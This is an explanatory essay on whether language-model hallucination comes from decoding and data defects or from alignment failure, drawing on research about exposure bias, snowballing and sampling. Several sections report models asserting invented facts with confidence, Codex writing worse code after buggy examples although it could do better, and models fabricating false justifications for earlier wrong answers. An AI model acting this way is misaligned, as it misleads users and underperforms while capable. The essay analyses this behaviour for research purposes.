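# Is language-model hallucination a decoding and data defect or an alignment failure?

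## What is in dispute when hallucination is called a defect or an alignment failure?

A language model assigns probabilities to text and writes by choosing among likely continuations. It hallucinates when it produces a fluent statement that is false or that the document it was given does not support. Between 2018 and 2022, most researchers in text generation attributed hallucination to fixable faults in training procedure, decoding and data (the defect view). Some alignment researchers, who study the gap between what AI systems do and what people want from them, thought the problem was the training objective itself, which taught models to produce plausible text but not to assert only what they had grounds to assert (the alignment view).

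A small case shows the disagreement. In May 2025, for *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

On the defect view, the date was probably rare or missing in the training text, and random sampling then produced something that looked like a date. Better data or a lookup tool would fix it. On the alignment view, the main problem is that the model answered even though the prompt allowed it not to. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) holds that a confident wrong answer with no detectable warning signal "is not a misalignment phenomenon", because the model is attempting the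 task in good faith. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) treats hallucination as a stable result of using an imperfect reward to train a system that aims for fluency, and does not call it an error. The disagreement is partly about models and partly about the words "hallucination" and "alignment", each of which has at least two meanings in this literature.

### From training text to an answer

Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining the model assigns, at every position in a huge body of text, a probability to each token that could come next. An optimiser adjusts the weights (the model's internal numbers, written θ) to lower the maximum-likelihood loss:

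$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$. The loss falls when the model gives that token more probability, and it has no term for truth. People who write "his birthday is" nearly always follow it with a date. A model without the date in its weights therefore gets the lowest loss by spreading probability over many dates and leaving very little for "unknown".

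Decoding turns the model's token probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, while beam search extends several candidate texts at once and returns the one with the highest total probability. Sampling draws tokens at random, usually from a shortened list. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. If a model has spread its probability over many dates, greedy decoding will tend to repeat one wrong date, while sampling will tend to give a different date each time.

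Two further training stages turn this predictor into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes both for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), contractors write example answers and training continues on them, again by maximum likelihood. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to give each answer a score $r$. For each pair of answers, its training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the score of the preferred answer, $r_l$ is the score of the other, and σ turns the difference into a probability. Reinforcement learning then moves the assistant towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT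 model. Truth matters at this stage only as far as the contractors can recognise it and prefer it. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness in training and the other two only in the final evaluation.

### Unsupported and false

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) mostly covers tasks that supply a source, such as an article to summarise, a table to describe or a sentence to translate. It defines hallucination as output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to that source. In one example, an article reports that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 is an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the article. A summary that adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is an extrinsic hallucination, because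 the article doesn't mention this, though it may well be true. The survey therefore distinguishes faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world.

An answer can be false without being a hallucination, or true but unfaithful to its source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both cases with the Olympics. If a model whose training data stop in September 2023 is asked at the end of 2024 about the latest Summer Games, "Tokyo, 2021" is false, but it agrees with everything the model learned from, and *HalluLens* does not count it as hallucination. If a model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is true but unfaithful to the document. Some theorists define hallucination without reference to the real world. In the framework that *Innovation*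 (2026) uses, a fact is whatever the distribution of training documents contains, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces statements absent from Wikipedia.

This matters for explanations as well as definitions. The birthday question came with no source document, so a theory of how models learn to stray from their sources does not obviously explain it. A remedy for one kind of error may even worsen the other. A model that has memorised more facts should invent fewer birthdays, but it also has more memorised material that could override the document about Mars. Bang and colleagues also note that abstaining when uncertain prevents invented content without adding knowledge, whereas retrieving documents adds knowledge.

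### The causes that researchers accepted in 2022

Ji and colleagues' survey collected the explanations of hallucination current at the time, and its list is a good statement of the defect view. The first explanation is that many datasets pair a source with a human-written reference that contains more information than the source. WIKIBIO, a dataset for generating short biographies, uses the infobox of a Wikipedia page as the source and the page's first sentence as the target. The survey cites Dhingra and colleagues' finding that 62% of those first sentences contain information missing from the infobox. A model trained on such pairs learns to add information that isn't in its source. In open-ended dialogue, the mismatch is part of the task, since a good reply often introduces something new.

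Mismatched training pairs cannot explain all hallucination, because Parikh and colleagues still found it in a dataset with very little mismatch. Ji and colleagues therefore also look for causes in the network. The encoder, which converts the input into an internal representation, can learn false correlations between parts of the training data. The decoder, which writes the output, can attend to the wrong part of the input and mix up two similar entities. The way it selects tokens may also matter, since Dziri and colleagues found more hallucination with strategies that increase diversity, such as top-k sampling. Ji and colleagues conjecture that the added randomness is responsible.

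Exposure bias is a subtler candidate. During maximum-likelihood training, the model always predicts the next token from correct, human-written text (a practice called teacher forcing), but in use it continues its own output. One wrong token gives it a context that training never covered, and errors can accumulate as the text gets longer. The last candidate is parametric knowledge, the information stored in the model's weights. Longpre and colleagues found that large pretrained models favour this knowledge over the text they receive, as in the Mars example.

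The survey traces each of these causes to a part of the pipeline and proposes fixing it there: filtering the pairs, redesigning the encoder, reducing randomness towards the end of a sentence, or training with reinforcement learning to counter exposure bias. Engineers still work this way. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026), of the Canadian bank CIBC, sort causes into model, data and context and match a fix to each. For example, they recommend retrieval over retraining when the data are out of date.

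The catalogue explains unsupported output fairly convincingly, but it is less clear how well it explains plain falsehood. The birthday prompt is an example of generative question answering, and Ji and colleagues remark that work on hallucination in that task was at an early stage and had no standard definition. Their catalogue treats stored knowledge mainly as a source of error, because it can override the source text. It hardly addresses what a model does when it has neither a source text nor the stored fact.

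### The alignment view at its strongest

If engineers made every repair on that list, the references would be clean, the encoder would represent its input correctly, the decoder would pick the most likely token, and training would match use. The model would then do very well what its loss rewards, which is to continue text as people would have continued it. People asked for a birthday mostly give one, because they have the information. A model that imitates them reproduces their confidence without the information behind it. The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* makes this argument about imitation training in general. On this account, the invented date is not a malfunction, and better engineering towards the same training objective will not remove it.

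Alignment researchers had also said what the target should have been. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) includes honesty among its criteria and defines calibration to mean that a model claiming 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. The same passage rejects the shortcut of imitating the replies one would expect from a humble and honest expert.

Better prediction helps with facts that the training text states often enough to learn. If a model had the date in its weights, the most likely continuation would also be the true one. Better prediction helps less with arbitrary facts that the text states once or never, and Kalai and colleagues argue that some errors would survive pretraining even on error-free data.

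### Two meanings of misalignment

So far "alignment failure" has had only a loose meaning. An appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, tries to make the idea measurable. It calls a model intent misaligned if the model outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it is capable of both outputting A and telling situations in which the user wants A from those in which the user wants B. A model counts as capable even if the behaviour appears only with a better prompt, or after fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used.

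The experiment behind this definition used 158 short programming problems. The researchers placed three solved examples before each problem, either correct or with subtle bugs such as off-by-one errors. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, which showed that it could have done better. The gap grew with model size, and an explicit instruction to write correct code despite earlier bugs closed only a little of it. The researchers concluded that Codex was misaligned. They had measured its ability to write better code, which is one of the definition's two conditions, but for the other they assumed that light fine-tuning would teach the model to detect the instruction. They thought it unlikely that strange inputs had merely thrown the model off, because public code is full of such bugs. They offer the conditions as sufficient for misalignment, not necessary,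 so a model that doesn't meet them could still be misaligned. A footnote adds that the definition has "various problems and subtleties".

In the birthday example, the test's output A is a refusal, since the user asked for a date only if the model knew it. Any chatbot can write "I don't know", but knowing when to write it is hard, because it requires something inside the model that differs between dates it has stored and dates it has not. The test counts the invented date as misalignment if that difference exists, but not otherwise, because the model could not then have done better.

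Ouyang and colleagues use "misaligned" differently, applying it to the training objective. They list making up facts among the unintended behaviours of language models, and attribute these behaviours to the gap between predicting the next token on a web page and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. This usage doesn't require showing that a particular model could have avoided a particular error. They also had a practical reason to avoid that stricter question, because assessing honesty means comparing an output with the model's "belief", and they saw no way to infer beliefs from a black box. They measured truthfulness instead, with separate measures for invented content in tasks with a source and for false answers about the world.

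Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, had already laid out the distinction underlying these two usages. A system is behaviour aligned if it does what people want, and intent aligned if it is trying to, even if it makes honest mistakes. They doubted that anyone could yet say whether current systems have intentions. They also classified factual inaccuracies in web text as misspecified data, which they counted as a source of misalignment. Under this broad classification, a dirty dataset, the standard example of a defect, is also an alignment problem.

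The table takes four cases and gives the verdict under each meaning.

| Case | Codex test | Looser sense: the objective omits honesty |
|---|---|---|
| The birthday is not in the weights, and nothing inside the model marks its absence | Misalignment not shown | Misaligned |
| The birthday is not in the weights, and the model's internal state separates stored dates from missing ones | Misaligned | Misaligned |
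| A summariser trained on clean references writes 2021 for 2019 because its encoder misreads the article | Misalignment not shown | Objective still omits honesty, but did not cause this error |
| A summariser adds details because its references did, though it can follow a request to leave them out | Misaligned | Misaligned, through the data |

People are most likely to talk past each other about the first row, because both sides can agree on every fact about the model and still reach different conclusions. The last row raises a different problem, because on the defect view it is an ordinary data fault.

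### Three tests for the evidence

Three questions can settle much of the dispute: which intervention removes the error, whether the model had the information to avoid it, and how the error changes with scale and RLHF. These questions are more empirical than the choice of definitions, which will not settle much.

The evidence favours the defect view if errors disappear when researchers change the decoder, clean the references or train the model on its own output, all without changing the training target. It favours the alignment view if errors persist until training gives credit for abstaining. But reinforcement learning can involve both kinds of change. Ji and colleagues list it as a remedy for exposure bias, since the model learns from text it generated, and Ouyang and colleagues use it to change the target. A fall in hallucination after reinforcement learning therefore fits both views until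 someone separates the two effects.

A model could avoid an error by using either the fact itself or some sign that it lacks the fact. The three different birthdays a model gave for Kalai hint at such a sign, because a model that had firmly stored one date would tend to repeat it. But three samples are weak evidence, and variation in the answers does not show that the model can use that variation to decide when to abstain.

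The Codex researchers looked for alignment problems because they wanted to find problems that greater capability would leave in place or make worse. An encoder's misreadings should become rarer as models improve, but a model's disposition to answer even when it doesn't know may not. The overall error rate is a poor measure of this disposition, since a larger model stores more facts and so meets fewer questions it cannot answer. A better measure is how often a model asserts something when it lacks the fact. Whether RLHF lowers or raises that rate should depend a good deal on whether the people ranking the answers can tell a well-founded date from an invented one.

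## Does exposure bias cause hallucination?

Exposure bias fits the defect view better than most causes on Ji and colleagues' list. If it produces hallucination, the fault lies in how training feeds text to the model, and engineers could fix it without changing what they want the model to write. It could also affect a model that has all the information it needs, because one bad token might lead to errors in the rest of the output. Most of the direct evidence comes from machine translation, where a hallucination is a fluent translation with little or no connection to the source sentence.

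### From one wrong word to a detached translation

A translation model predicts each token from the source sentence and the prefix, which is the translation so far. In teacher forcing, the prefix is always correct, and it reveals a lot about the next token. After "Do not drive or use", the next word is probably "machines", whatever the German source contains. The model can therefore reach quite a low loss while relying mostly on the prefix. If such a model gets an early token wrong after training, it continues the wrong sentence, and each token it adds makes the prefix fit the source less.

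Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, give an example from a translation model trained only on medical text. The model translated a line from the Koran, "So höre nicht auf die Ableugner" (roughly, "so do not listen to those who deny the truth"), as "Do not drive or use machines." It kept the negation but replaced the rest with a warning about medicines.

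Even a small error rate gives this plenty of chances to happen. Suppose a model picks a wrong token 1% of the time, independently at each step. The chance of at least one error in 50 tokens is then

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.395,$$

or a little over 39%. How much harm that does depends on what happens next. In a text that contains an error, the first one leaves about 27 tokens still to write, on average. If the model recovers at once and goes back to erring 1% of the time, the text will contain about 1.3 wrong tokens in all. If half of the later tokens are wrong, it will contain about 14. A first error is hard to avoid in a long text, so the dispute is mainly about recovery.

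Research on detached translations under the name "hallucination" goes back to a team at Google. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (cited in later papers as Lee et al.), Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) found that many variants of the translation networks of the time could produce text "completely untethered from the source material". According to *Hallucination*, a blog summary of the work, they inserted a single extra token into German sentences that their model had translated well, and counted a hallucination when the new translation shared almost no words with the old one. They could induce hallucinations in 73% of sentences with greedy decoding and 48% with beam search. A small model using the transformer architecture, which underlies today's language models, hallucinated about 15% of the time. These rates come from a deliberate search for hallucinations,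 so they are weak evidence of how often models hallucinate in ordinary use.

The experiment showed how easily a model's output can stop reflecting the source, but it isn't evidence that exposure bias was the cause, because the researchers perturbed the source and left the prefix unchanged. Adding perturbed source sentences to the training data worked as a remedy. The blog summary also reports that one attempt to stabilise the decoder made hallucination more common. That attempt replaced the decoder's recurrent cells with a kind that cannot behave chaotically. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) later distinguished hallucinations under perturbation, like these, from natural hallucinations, which occur on unaltered input and are the kind Wang and Sennrich studied.

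### Minimum risk training

Wang and Sennrich trained models to translate German medical text into English, then tested them on medical text and on four other domains: IT, law, the Koran and subtitles. They compared ordinary maximum-likelihood training with minimum risk training, which minimises

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)} \; \sum_{\tilde y \in S(x)} \tilde P(\tilde y \mid x; \theta)\, \Delta(\tilde y, y).$$

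Here $x$ is a source sentence, $y$ is its human translation, and $S(x)$ is a set of candidate translations that the model samples (four in these experiments). $\tilde P$ is the model's probability for a candidate, rescaled so that the probabilities in the set sum to one. $\Delta$ is the loss for that candidate, which in these experiments is one minus BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with the human one.

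Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set holds one candidate with a loss of 0.9 and a probability of 0.7, and another with a loss of 0.4 and a probability of 0.3. The risk is 0.75. Swapping the two probabilities lowers it to 0.55, so training shifts probability toward the candidate with the lower loss. Because the candidates are the model's own output, the model no longer learns only from correct prefixes. Wang and Sennrich used this method for fine-tuning after ordinary training.

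Two native German speakers judged the translations, counting one as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but its content was unrelated to the source. The ordinary models hallucinated in 1–2% of cases on medical text and 33–35% on the other domains. Minimum risk training cut the rate outside medicine from 35% to 29%, and from 33% to 26% in models that also used label smoothing, which trains a model to keep a little probability on tokens other than the correct one. Both reductions were statistically significant, on 500 sentences per system. BLEU on medical text hardly changed (58.9 before and 58.8 after, with label smoothing), so testing only on familiar text would have shown no benefit.

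To find the mechanism, the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to each successive token of the correct translation of each out-of-domain sentence. They did the same for a random distractor, an unrelated sentence of the same length from the medical test set. The ordinary model gave the correct translation clearly more probability for only the first few tokens, and after that it gave the two sentences about the same. Once such a model has started a wrong sentence, its later probabilities do little to stop it from finishing. Minimum risk training widened the gap at later tokens. On medical sources the ordinary model showed a similar pattern, but it favoured the correct first tokens so strongly that it rarely started a wrong sentence.

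This also explains an odd result about beam search. A hallucination that starts with low-probability tokens but continues with high-probability ones can end up with the highest total probability if the beam is wide enough to retain it through the first steps. The table gives the percentage of out-of-domain translations that were hallucinations.

| Training | Beam of 1 (greedy) | Beam of 4 | Beam of 50 |
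|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| The same, then minimum risk training | 24% | 29% | 33% |
| Maximum likelihood with label smoothing | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| The same, then minimum risk training | 24% | 26% | 32% |

The figures for beams of 1 and 50 rest on 200 sentences per system, so a difference of three or four points could easily be chance, although minimum risk training comes out ahead in every pair. The rise with beam size matters more for the defect view. A wider beam is a better search for the text that the model considers most probable, and here better search produced more hallucination. The bad translations were therefore not slips by the decoder, because the model's own probabilities favoured them. (In the 2018 work beam search had lowered the rate, but those researchers used other networks and provoked the errors by disturbing the source.)

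### How much of the reduction comes from exposure bias?

Like reinforcement learning, minimum risk training changes the target, from single tokens to a score for the whole translation. A hallucinated translation shares few words with the human one, so it gets a high loss and training directly lowers its probability. That could reduce hallucination even if teacher forcing had done no harm.

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) partly separate the effect of exposing a model to its own output from the effect of the reward. They took a German–English model trained on news and adapted it to transcripts of talks with reinforcement learning on its own samples. When the reward was BLEU, the model's score on the talks rose from 20.4 to as much as 24.9, and to 27.1 with minimum risk training. When every sample earned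 the same reward, the model still trained on its own output, but its score rose by about 0.1 at best, so exposure to that output was not enough without an informative reward.

That weakens the case for exposure bias but doesn't settle it. Kiegeland and Kreutzer measured BLEU, not hallucination. A model also cannot learn from a constant reward how to continue from a bad prefix, since the reward reinforces good and bad continuations alike. Kiegeland and Kreutzer interpret their results as support for Wang and Sennrich, because wide beams did less damage after reinforcement learning.

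A simpler objection is that about four-fifths of the hallucinations remained after minimum risk training. The ordinary model, with the same exposure bias throughout, hallucinated in 1–2% of medical sentences and about a third of non-medical sentences, so unfamiliar input explains far more of the variation than the training method does. Wang and Sennrich claim only that exposure bias is partly to blame, which their results support.

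Their setting was also extreme, since people would rarely use a medical translation model to translate Koran verses. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) note that existing methods for dealing with translation hallucinations fall short when models are not artificially encouraged to hallucinate.

### Do models recover from their own errors?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested directly whether language models recover from their own errors. They trained models on Wikipedia articles and had each model continue both human-written prefixes and prefixes it had generated itself. Then they divided the quality score for continuations of human-written prefixes by the score for continuations of model-generated ones. If errors accumulate, this ratio should be well above 1 and should grow with prefix length. It stayed at about 1.01 or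 below for prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, with no meaningful growth, and longer prefixes gave similar results. Human raters saw a gap of about 1% in quality and 3% in consistency with the preceding text.

Quality fell substantially only when the researchers corrupted the prefix themselves. Replacing 30% of its tokens with random ones lowered quality by about 10%. When they scrambled the word order of a prefix and let the model continue, the effect faded as the text got longer. They call this self-recovery, and suggest that a model's own prefixes stay within its "comfort zone".

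But the recovery they measured was in fluency. One of their samples continues a biography of Air Vice Marshal Frank Headlam from a prefix that the model wrote. In it, he is chief flying instructor at "Moth City" and flies Japanese Zero fighters just after the war. The sentences are grammatical and on topic, and none of the measures tests whether they are true. The model also had no source text to drift away from, so this experiment could not have detected the failure that Wang and Sennrich describe. He and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that picked words with no regard for context would pass their test easily.

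*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) measured the drift from source to prefix in translation models. Its method traces each prediction back through the network and divides the credit for it among the input tokens. The shares sum to one, so a larger share for the prefix means a smaller share for the source.

When their English–French model continued its own translations, the source's measured contribution to its predictions was higher than when it continued human ones. This agrees with He and colleagues, since ordinary model output does not make a model rely less on its source. But when the researchers supplied a prefix from an unrelated sentence, the source's contribution dropped sharply at every position, even when the prefix was a single token. Recovery therefore seems to depend on what kind of error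 comes first. A slightly odd word in an otherwise sound translation does little harm, but the start of a different sentence can make the model stop using its source altogether.

Voita and colleagues also ran something close to the missing control for minimum risk training. They kept the maximum-likelihood objective but replaced 10% of the tokens in the training prefixes with random ones, so the model practiced with faulty prefixes without any reward. When the model was given unrelated prefixes, the source's share of influence rose, though less than under minimum risk training. Corrupting the source sentences instead made it fall. These results are better evidence that teacher forcing makes models over-rely on the prefix than the drop in hallucinations is, but they measure the balance of influence, and the team did not count hallucinations. They also found that models trained on more data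 relied more on the source, so this part of the problem may shrink without any change in method.

Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, attribute hallucination to a poor representation of the source sentence, present before the decoder writes anything, rather than to exposure bias. They trained an English–German model on news, ran it on transcripts of talks and flagged the 652 of 7,883 translations that shared almost nothing with the human version. For each layer of the network, they then trained a small classifier to predict the translated words from that layer's internal state. At the embedding layer, which represents words before the network has combined them, the classifier was right 39.0% of the time over the whole test set but only 28.6% on the flagged sentences. The later encoder layers widened this gap only slightly, so most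 of the problem was already present in the embeddings.

They disabled either the decoder's self-attention, through which the model reads its prefix, or its cross-attention, through which it reads the source. They concluded that cross-attention was the vulnerable part and that self-attention was not implicated. Results from the fifth of the six layers support this fairly well, since the accuracy gap between all sentences and flagged ones stayed at about 11 points without self-attention but shrank to about 2 without cross-attention. The last layer is harder to interpret because disabling cross-attention left accuracy at about 5% for both groups, so there was hardly any room for a gap.

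A bigger limitation is that these decoder probes used the target sentence instead of the model's own output. Exposure bias appears only when the prefix is wrong, so a test with correct prefixes could not have detected it. The results are also correlational, since hard words would make a sentence both poorly represented and badly translated.

The two explanations are more compatible than the papers suggest. A poorly represented source makes a wrong opening more likely, and over-reliance on the prefix then makes the model continue from it. If so, exposure bias makes detached translations worse and more frequent but rarely starts them.

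### Snowballing

The next version of the idea concerned chatbots' false statements about the world. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model would make a false claim to support an earlier wrong answer even though it could identify that claim as false. They wrote 500 yes/no questions for each of three tasks: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities.

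On yes-or-no problems that take several steps of computation, ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. A model that answers in its first token has only one step in which to compute the answer. The answers were often wrong, and an explanation always followed. GPT-4, for instance, said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745 (the product is 9685). When the researchers put each false claim to the same model in a new session, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

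The prime task's results are hard to interpret because every number in it was prime. A model that leans towards "No" would get the first question wrong and then correctly reject the false factor, without any snowballing. The other two tasks are more convincing because the model had to answer "Yes" wrongly and then "No" correctly. Decoding was greedy, so random sampling cannot explain the errors.

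Snowballing resembles exposure bias, since in both cases an early error leads to later ones, but it may have a different cause. Exposure bias arises when a model has to continue text unlike the text it was trained on. The wrong answer "No, 9677 is not prime" is a familiar kind of sentence, and people who write such sentences usually go on to give a factor. A model that predicted human text perfectly would give one too. Zhang and colleagues blame training that makes models stay consistent with their context, much as Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples. If they are right, training a model on its own output would not help unless that training also favoured retracting wrong answers. They suggest fine-tuning on texts in which a wrong solution is followed by an apology and a correct one, which changes what the model learns to imitate.

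The evidence from snowballing partly supports each view. The models often had the information to avoid the false claim, which favours the alignment view. But asking them to think step by step before answering, with no new training, removed every error on the senator questions and left error rates of at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. The defect view would predict this improvement. When GPT-4 still failed, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time.

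These were 2023 models, tested on puzzles chosen to make them fail. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a single-author preprint, Chakrabarti (2026) looked for the same effect in long factual answers from newer open models of the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama families, checking each claim against the web. In Qwen3 models, an unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio of the two probabilities rose from 1.08 in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Part of this effect could arise because some topics are hard throughout. Chakrabarti compared claims only within answers that mixed supported and unsupported ones, which reduces that problem but doesn't remove it.

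The preprint's own figures don't support its conclusion that bigger models are less reliable, at least as a general statement. After a supported claim, the chance that the next one was unsupported fell from 74% to 29% between the same two models. Multiplying by the ratios shows that the chance after an unsupported claim also fell, from about 80% to about 50%. On one benchmark, the largest Qwen3 model's rate of unsupported claims rose from 11% at the start of an answer to about 28% at the end, a relative increase of 153%, while the smallest model's rate rose from 63% to about 72%. Errors in the larger model do lead to more errors relative to its low starting rate, but it remains far more accurate throughout.

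Chakrabarti also intervened during generation. At risky positions, a procedure compared the model's token probabilities with a stronger model's and reduced the weight of tokens on which the two disagreed unusually strongly. When applied only between an unsupported claim and the next claim, it prevented 21–60% of the unsupported claims that would otherwise have followed. This is more direct evidence of snowballing than the ratios. However, some of the improvement may come from the knowledge of the stronger model, which the procedure consults at each of these steps, even though Chakrabarti held the average disagreement between the two models fixed.

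## How much of hallucination comes from random sampling?

Zhang and colleagues found snowballing under greedy decoding, which uses no random sampling. Many systems do sample their text, however, and Ji and colleagues conjectured that this randomness makes hallucination worse. This conjecture is one of the easiest parts of the defect view to test, because an engineer can turn sampling off without retraining the model.

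### Why models sample at all

The obvious alternative to sampling is to choose the most likely text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) that this works badly for open-ended writing. They gave OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search began a sentence about a study by researchers from the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, then repeated the university's name over and over. Across 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, greedy decoding ended in a loop 74% of the time and beam search 29% of the time, compared with 0.3% for human text.

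Each time a model repeats a phrase, the probability that it will repeat it again rises, which sustains the loop. Holtzman and colleagues also conjectured that human writing is never the most probable text, since people avoid stating the obvious. If so, a larger model with the same training objective would probably still write dull text under greedy decoding.

Sampling straight from the model's probabilities avoids the loops but produces nonsense. GPT-2 continued the unicorn story with "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a speaker who says "Lunch, marge." Holtzman and colleagues attributed this to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together get too much probability. Nucleus (top-p) sampling removes the tail by sampling only from the nucleus, the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p, with their probabilities rescaled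 to sum to one. If one token has a probability of 0.97, a nucleus with p = 0.9 contains only that token. If hundreds of tokens are about equally likely, it contains most of them. Top-k sampling keeps the same number of tokens in both cases. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.95, GPT-2 ended in a loop only 0.4% of the time, and the average probability of its words was close to that of human text.

None of these measurements tested whether the text was factually true. Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a "nonzero true probability". "True" here refers to the real distribution of text, so a wrong birth year that someone might plausibly write also has nonzero true probability.

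### Ignorance and chance in one example

Suppose a model is unsure when someone was born and gives three possible years probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Suppose also that it is calibrated, so that over many such questions the first year is right 40% of the time and each of the others 30%. Greedy decoding always writes the first year and is wrong 60% of the time. Full sampling is right with probability

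$$0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.34,$$

so it is wrong 66% of the time. Randomness adds six points to an error of 60 points that comes from ignorance. Top-p sampling at 0.9 changes nothing here, because it takes all three years to reach 0.9.

Sampling a single answer from a calibrated model, instead of taking the most probable one, lowers expected accuracy by the highest probability minus the sum of the squared probabilities. This loss is zero when the model puts all its probability on one answer or spreads it evenly over many. With an even spread over 365 birthdays, for example, greedy decoding and sampling are each wrong 364 times in 365. The loss is largest when one answer has a probability of 0.5 and the rest is spread thinly over many others. Greedy decoding is then wrong half the time and sampling nearly three-quarters of the time, a gap close to the maximum of 25 percentage points.

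Lowering the temperature is a milder way to reduce randomness. The model's raw token scores are divided by the temperature before they become probabilities, so values below 1 favour the most likely tokens, and a temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), which deals with industrial uses, asserts without testing that low temperature cannot prevent errors caused by missing or outdated knowledge. The arithmetic supports this claim, because dividing every score by the same positive number does not change which tokens rank highest. A low temperature also does not make a model abstain unless "I don't know" was already among its most likely answers.

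However, the example covers only one fact. In a longer text, a badly chosen token becomes part of the context for everything after it, so sampling could cause more errors than it does in the example.

### What happened when researchers turned sampling off

In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) measured how much random sampling adds to hallucination. They took 16,000 short claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose annotators had paraphrased or altered sentences from Wikipedia. Half of the claims were true, such as that shortness of breath is a symptom of lung cancer, and half were false. They had five models continue each claim. The models ranged from 126 million to 530 billion parameters and were all pretrained on the same text.

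The researchers filtered out opinions, questions and other text with nothing to check, then computed the named-entity error, which is the share of named people, places, organisations and other things in a continuation that do not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. The table shows the results for true prompts. The fourth column is the greedy error divided by the top-p error, and the last is the rate of repetition at the end of greedy continuations.

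| Parameters | Error with top-p 0.9 | Error with greedy decoding | Share of error remaining | Repetition (greedy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.7% | 48.6% | 76% | 59% |
| 357 million | 56.7% | 43.0% | 76% | 45% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.4% | 39.9% | 76% | 33% |
| 8.3 billion | 40.6% | 28.1% | 69% | 19% |
| 530 billion | 33.3% | 20.9% | 63% | 16% |

On this measure, randomness accounts for about a quarter of the errors in the three smaller models and more than a third in the largest. Greedy decoding made the 1.3-billion-parameter model about as accurate as a model six times its size that used top-p sampling, but most of the errors remained at every size. Larger models made far fewer errors under greedy decoding, while sampling still added 12 to 15 points, so sampling's share of the total grew.

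False prompts raised the error rate, to 40.5% with top-p sampling and 28.0% with greedy decoding in the largest model. When a prompt claimed that *Modern Family* is solely a Dutch sitcom, a model using greedy decoding added that it was the first Dutch series produced in HD. With top-p sampling, the gap between true and false prompts widened from 4 points in the smallest model to 7 in the largest. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at imitating a prompt, including its false claims, which resembles what Codex did after buggy examples. The evidence for their suggestion is weak, because the gap did not grow steadily with model size under greedy decoding.

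### What the entity measure can miss

The measure can miss errors in which a continuation connects the right names in the wrong way. Given a prompt saying that Leonardo DiCaprio had a supporting role in *What's Eating Gilbert Grape*, a model using greedy decoding repeatedly stated that the film was shot in Endora, Iowa. Endora is the story's fictional setting, and the crew filmed in Texas. The measure would still count "Endora" as correct if the article it checks against mentioned the setting. It also accepts partial matches, so an invented person could pass by sharing a surname with someone in the article. It penalises true statements about anything the article leaves out, too.

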